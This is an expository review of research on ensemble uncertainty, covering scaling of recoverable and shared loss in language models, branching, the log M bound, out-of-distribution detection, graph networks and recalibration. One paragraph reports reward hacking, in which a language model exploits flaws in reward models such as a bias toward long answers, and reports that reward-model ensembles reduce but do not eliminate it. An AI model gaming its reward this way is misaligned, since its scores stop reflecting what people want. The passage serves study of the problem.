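Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured this for models that predict the next piece of a text from what comes before it. Part of such a model's expected negative log-likelihood is unavoidable, because a text can continue in several ways. This part, E, is the average entropy of the true distribution. The rest, the avoidable loss, is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's prediction from the true distribution.

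Let L̄ be the members' average loss and L_ens the loss of their combined prediction. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E).

Combining the members removes the recoverable loss, L̄ − L_ens, and leaves the shared loss, L_ens − E. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues mostly combine members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities, exponentiating, and rescaling the result to sum to one. With this method, the recoverable loss for a given context depends only on the members' predictions, so one can compute it without knowing the next word.

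Suppose the next word is one of two, each with a true probability of ½, and two members give the first word probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. Their average loss is 0.99 and the unavoidable loss is 0.69, so the avoidable loss is 0.30. Combining their predictions with a normalized geometric mean gives the first word a probability of 0.82, with a loss of 0.96. This removes 0.03 of the avoidable loss and leaves 0.27, because both members overestimate the probability of the first word.

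Some shared loss occurs when the network is too small for any parameter setting to reproduce the truth. Exact Bayesian inference over the same network would have this loss too. But members can also share errors where an exact posterior would show uncertainty. In the straight-line example, every member of an ordinary ensemble ends at the same weights, so they share all their error, while the exact posterior still has a variance of 4.6 at x = 3. Shared loss is therefore only an upper limit on the error that comes from misspecification.

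### How both parts shrink with size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared models of many sizes on web text collected in August 2026, which few of the models could have seen in training. In most of the ensembles, the models differ only in their random seed. The Qwen pairs combine models of similar size from two generations, trained on different data. The paper's own character models predict one byte at a time. In each family, both parts of the loss fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters N. An exponent of 0.2 means that the loss is proportional to N^(−0.2).

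| Family | Parameters | Members | Exponent, recoverable loss | Exponent, shared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million–405 million | 8–10 | 0.200 | 0.285 |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 76 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 0.162 | 0.240 |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 191 million–1.3 billion | 3 | 0.152 | 0.256 |
| Qwen2.5 with Qwen3 | 0.5 billion–15 billion | 2 | 0.118 | 0.276 |
| Delphi | 447 million–9.7 billion | 3 | 0.200 | 0.326 |
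| Character models | 0.9 million–170 million | 2–3 | 0.082 | 0.170 |

In the Delphi models, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces recoverable loss by about 37% and shared loss by about 53%. As the models grow, ensemble members differ less, but their shared error falls faster. Disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell at similar rates in the public model families, with exponents between 0.117 and 0.194.

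The recoverable share of the avoidable loss therefore grows with size, from 9.3% for the smallest Delphi models to 14.4% for the largest. These figures include a correction for the small number of members, because a pair recovers only about half of what an unlimited ensemble would. They also depend on E, which is unknown. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that E is between 0.260 and 0.334 nats per byte of text, where the upper end is the lowest loss of any model they tested. The Delphi figures use the upper end, while the lower end gives 7.6% and 8.7%, which is hardly any growth. If E were below a threshold between 0.14 and 0.20, depending on the model family, the share in the public models would shrink with size. The exponents for shared loss also depend on E, but those for recoverable loss do not, because measuring how much members differ requires no estimate of E.

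When extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the central estimates of the share range from 13% for the character models to 33% for the Qwen pairs. Even at 33%, two thirds of the avoidable loss would be common to all members.

Although the recoverable share is small, disagreement can still show where the members are wrong. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth and tried to predict the members' error in each context. For the largest Qwen pair, the recoverable loss explained 54% of the variation in error between contexts, compared with 10% for the entropy of one member's prediction. For the largest Pythia models, the figures were 35% and 27%, but in the character models one member's entropy was the better predictor at every size. Because the test treats the stronger model as the truth, it misses any error that model shares with the ensemble.

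### Ensembles against one larger model

Anyone who can train several networks could train one larger network instead. An ensemble has the lower loss only if combining its members reduces the loss more than the extra size would. Because the recoverable loss falls more slowly with size than the total avoidable loss, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues prove that ensembles must have the lower loss beyond some size if both power laws continue to hold.

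That size may be very large. When two Pythia models are compared with one that has twice the parameters and the same training data, the estimated crossover is between 2.9 trillion and 1.6 quadrillion parameters per member. For the DataDecide models trained on C4, it is between 20 billion and 750 billion when the ensemble and the larger model use the same training computation. Most of the ensembles that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured still had a higher loss than the larger model. The exceptions were mainly on specialised material, such as chess games and chemical formulas, where members can differ several times as much as on web text.

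Whether one pair of DataDecide models beat a single model depended on the single model's size and training data. Each model in the pair had 371 million parameters, and together they scored 0.559, where lower is better. They beat a single model with 759 million parameters and the same training data, which scored 0.565. They tied with a 598-million-parameter model that used the same amount of computation to train on more data. None of these models had been trained optimally for the given budget.

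Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that an ensemble of image classifiers beats its individual members. But on CIFAR-10, one wider network reached nearly the same squared error as an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks, and both improved on a single ResNet-18 largely on the same images. Accuracy on shifted data had the same relationship to accuracy on ordinary data for ensembles as for single networks, so ensembles were more robust only to the extent that they were more accurate on ordinary data.

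The later scaling results answer part of this argument because they predict that the balance changes with size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that ensembles can outperform larger single language models when training reuses the same data many times with carefully tuned regularisation. But Abe and colleagues' conclusion still mostly holds for language models at the sizes measured so far and with ordinary training. It applies only to marginal predictions, since a single network cannot reproduce an ensemble's joint predictions.

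### Members that branch from one training run

One way to make an ensemble with less compute is to train one network for a while, copy it, and continue training the copies on the remaining data in different orders. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with their character models. The table shows how much of the recoverable loss remained, compared with two entirely separate runs. The ranges cover models of different sizes.

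| Share of training in common | Recoverable loss kept |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90–104% |
| 2.5% | 83–97% |
| 12.5% | 66–72% |
| 62.5% | 25–38% |
| 62.5%, then only LoRA adapters trained | 9–18% |

If f is the fraction of training that the networks share, the loss of diversity is roughly 0.857 × f^0.445. Branching halfway through gives up about 63% of the recoverable loss and saves only a quarter of the training work for a pair. The formula cannot hold all the way to the end of training, because it gives a loss of 86% at f = 1, when the two networks are identical and the loss must be 100%. There was also only one parent run for each size.

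The LoRA pairs did worse than one fully trained continuation, even with their predictions combined. This is another reason to expect little from ensembles of adapters, which still did worse than uniform guessing on science questions in the comparison by Samplawski and colleagues. Larger adapters improved each member but never restored half the diversity of full copies.

Methods that sample around one trained solution, such as SWAG, the Laplace approximation and Bayesian adapters, face the same limit more severely because they cannot reach the different solutions that separate training runs find. Adding noise can always widen their distributions, but it does not produce alternative solutions that fit the data. Consistent with this, experiments by Jordahn and colleagues found that sampling around a solution helped a single network but not large ensembles of separately trained networks.

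Shared pretraining has a similar effect on reward models. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them, and the language model is then trained to get high scores. The language model can learn to exploit flaws in the reward model, which is called reward hacking. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, built ensembles of reward models to make this harder. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalised better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat a single reward model. Neither eliminated reward hacking, because some errors appeared in every member. If all members overrate long answers, for instance, their average does too, and their agreement makes the high scores look reliable.

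### The log M bound

Even members with nothing in common can only disagree up to a point. In an ensemble of M equally weighted members, the averaged probability p̄(y) of any label is at least pₘ(y)/M, because member m alone contributes that much. The ratio pₘ(y)/p̄(y) is therefore at most M, which gives

KL(pₘ ‖ p̄) = Σ pₘ(y) log [pₘ(y)/p̄(y)] ≤ log M.

Disagreement is the average of these divergences over the members, so it is at most log M as well. It reaches log M only when no two members give any probability to the same label. For five members the limit is 1.61, although ten classes would allow up to 2.30.

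The same proof works if y stands for a whole sequence of labels, so any number of labels can provide at most log M of information about which member is right. A posterior over continuous weights has no such limit, because each new label can narrow it further. The limit is another way to describe the collapse onto one member discussed in the previous section.

Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, derive a related bound on the total entropy of the averaged prediction and warn that once members disagree as much as they can, a strange input and an even stranger one get the same score. A second problem is that disagreement is low when all members confidently extrapolate to the same wrong answer. This matters more in most real ensembles, because their disagreement stays far below log M.

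### Unfamiliar images

People often use disagreement among ensemble members to detect inputs unlike the training data, assuming that the members have learned nothing in common about such inputs. Aldomà and colleagues tested this with five small networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. One fifth of the test images were street-view house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. Total entropy tended to be high on the house numbers, but the members did not disagree systematically more on them than on the CIFAR-10 photographs. Among images on which the members were equally uncertain on average, disagreement fell as the proportion of house numbers in the test set rose.

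They then removed the images with the highest uncertainty and measured accuracy on the rest. Disagreement between members was the worst measure for choosing which images to remove. The average entropy of the members' predictions did better, as did the highest class probability, which can be computed without an ensemble.

These networks classified only about 68% of the photographs correctly, so the experiment is weak evidence about accurate classifiers. In D'Angelo and Fortuin's more accurate ensembles, differences between members did separate photographs from house numbers, but the entropy of the averaged prediction separated them better.

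Abe and colleagues explain why members can differ more on unfamiliar images without adding information. They measure a prediction's uncertainty as one minus the sum of its squared probabilities. An ensemble's uncertainty equals the average uncertainty of its members plus the variance between them, summed over classes. In a two-class problem, if one member gives the first class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, their average uncertainty is 0.34, the variance is 0.08, and the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.42.

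In tests of 13 ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, the variance among members' predictions was higher on re-collected, differently sourced and corrupted images than on ordinary test images. Among images with the same average member uncertainty, however, the variance was nearly the same on shifted and ordinary data, and the remaining differences were a few percent or not statistically significant. The members differed more on shifted images because each was less certain, and a single network would also have shown this uncertainty.

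### Graph networks

Ensembles recover even less in graph neural networks, which make predictions about objects connected in a network, such as the atoms of a molecule or sensors on roads. In the common message-passing design, each layer updates an object's features using those of its neighbours. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) tested ensembles of five such networks on eight datasets. The ensembles failed worst at filling in missing traffic speeds on a road network.

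| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| The same Gaussian for every location | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One graph network | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Ensemble of five | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Graph network with random weights | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process on the graph | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant Gaussian but was so overconfident that its likelihood was much worse. The network with random weights, which was smaller and fitted by variational inference, did not have this problem.

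On the other datasets, ensembles improved only slightly on single networks. In classification, they gave the correct labels less than 1% more probability, compared with about 20% in well-known image experiments. In regression, the gain was typically about 5%, and 14% at best. Most of this gain came from averaging the predicted means. Replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one randomly chosen member gave almost the same likelihood on two of three datasets. Ensembles of ten networks gave similar results to ensembles of five.

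The members had not found the same weights, since a network with their averaged weights generally performed worse than a single member. They had found different weights for nearly the same function. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to message passing, which makes predictions similar at neighbouring nodes, and support the explanation with a bound. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all connections in the graph, of the squared difference between the predictions at the two ends. Suppose that the members fit the training nodes exactly and that their average energy is at most ρ. The argument then has three steps:

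- The average energy of the members equals the energy of their mean prediction plus the average energy of their deviations from it.
- The mean prediction also fits the training nodes, so its energy is at least E_min, the lowest energy with which any predictions can do so. At most ρ − E_min is left for the deviations.
- The deviations are zero at the training nodes, so they can only be large elsewhere by changing along the connections, which costs energy. Their total squared size is at most their energy divided by a number λ, which is small if some nodes are poorly connected to training nodes.

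The variance between members, summed over all nodes, is therefore at most (ρ − E_min)/λ. On a chain of nodes, for example, a deviation of 1 halfway between two training nodes has an energy of at least 1 if the training nodes are 4 steps apart, but the energy can be as little as 0.2 if they are 20 steps apart.

The bound limits disagreement only if ρ is small, and message passing tends to make ρ small but does not guarantee it. The bound also applies to the network with random weights, so it cannot explain why that network did better on the road data. Part of the cause must be how the ensemble members train.

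### What disagreement estimates

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a more basic reason for caution about measuring uncertainty by disagreement. The uncertainty that more data would remove is the entropy of the current prediction minus its entropy after unlimited further data. The disagreement measure replaces that unknown future entropy with the average entropy of the predictions from the current parameter draws, which in effect assumes that future data will look like data from the model itself.

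For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias and no flips yet, the predictive entropy is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and the average entropy over all possible biases is 0.50, so the disagreement is 0.19. Unlimited flips would remove none of the predictive entropy if the coin is fair, and all 0.69 if it always lands heads. The disagreement of 0.19 is the correct average reduction under the prior, but it is wrong for both of these coins.

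In the paper's experiments with simple models that allow exact inference, the error was large after only a few observations and shrank as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000. This is the best case, because the models could represent the truth and their posteriors were exact. For networks, the removable uncertainty also depends on which data one would collect and how the network learns from them.

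In Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' character models, adding training text beyond about 25 bytes per parameter barely reduced the differences between ensemble members. Those differences therefore do not mainly measure a lack of data.

Disagreement nevertheless works well for choosing which examples to label. In the paper's active-learning experiments, it beat predictive entropy, even though entropy was the better estimate of the long-run reduction. The proposed explanation is that active learning depends on a short-run quantity, how much the next label will reveal about the model's parameters, which disagreement estimated more accurately in the simple models.

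### More varied members

One can try to reduce shared errors by making the members less alike. Varying the order of the training data as well as the starting weights increased the recoverable loss in the character models by about 4%. Combining models from different generations helps somewhat more. At a billion parameters, the fitted recoverable loss is 0.029 nats per byte for the Qwen pairs and between 0.021 and 0.027 for members that differ only in their seed. But recoverable loss is measured against the average member, so averaging a strong model with a weak one can still be worse than using the strong one alone.

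Rewarding members for differing did not help. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split one run into two copies late in training and added a term to one copy's loss that favoured predictions unlike the other's. The recoverable loss rose to 2.3–2.7 times its former value, but the individual members became worse, which cancelled 93–106% of the gain. Ensembles of separate runs remained better. Randomised prior functions avoid some of this harm because they mainly change predictions far from the training data, but how much they help depends on the chosen prior.

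### Recalibrating members and their differences

One can also leave the members as they are and rescale how much they differ. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, do this with two constants. If fₘ is the vector of raw scores from member m and f̄ is the average over members, the new scores are

[f̄ + c₂(fₘ − f̄)] / c₁.

The constant c₁ is an ordinary temperature, and c₂ scales the differences between members. A softmax then turns each member's scores into probabilities, which are averaged as usual. Both constants are chosen to minimise the negative log-likelihood on held-out data.

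Suppose two members in a two-class problem have scores of 2.1 and 1.9 on a familiar input and 4 and 0 on an unfamiliar one. The averaged probabilities are 0.88 for the familiar input and 0.74 for the unfamiliar one. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 2, the scores become 2.2 and 1.8 on the familiar input and 6 and −2 on the unfamiliar one, and the averaged probabilities become 0.88 and 0.56. Ordinary temperature scaling of the averaged prediction cannot lower the probability for the unfamiliar input without also lowering it for the familiar one.

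Heiss and colleagues applied the method to ensembles of fine-tuned language models on six text classification tasks, using both the full training set and a tenth of it. The method reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15% compared with earlier calibration methods. On most of the datasets, five recalibrated members did better than fifty members with ordinary temperature scaling. For the fifty-member ensembles, the estimated disagreement was lower with the full training set on all six tasks, as it should be if it measures a lack of data.

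The method only rescales differences between ensemble members. Where all members agree, fₘ − f̄ is zero, so changing c₂ cannot correct an error they share. The held-out data also resemble the training data, so the c₂ that works best on them may be wrong for unfamiliar inputs. Mittal and colleagues found this when they tuned prior functions on biased samples. The experiments used rather large calibration sets.

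### A separate model of familiar inputs

Aldomà and colleagues argue that no amount of work on p(y | x, D) will reveal whether x itself is unusual. They propose to model the inputs as well and to use the joint distribution

p(x, y | D) = p(x | D) × p(y | x, D).

Weighting predictions by the input density gives a confident label for an implausible input a low score, even if all ensemble members agree on it. In a test with photographs and house numbers, weighting by the true density greatly improved decisions about which images to reject. The true density is not available in practice, so this result shows only what a perfect model of the inputs would achieve.

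Learned densities are much less reliable. Generative models sometimes assign unfamiliar images a higher likelihood than their training images, partly because simple images tend to score highly regardless of content. Measuring distance in a classifier's feature space avoids modelling every pixel, but feature collapse can make those distances misleading. A single joint score also does not distinguish strange inputs from uncertain labels, which call for different responses.

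Ensemble members can also share errors on ordinary inputs, as the language models do on web text. Neither disagreement between members nor a density model of the inputs can detect these errors. Finding them requires labelled data or a stronger model for comparison.
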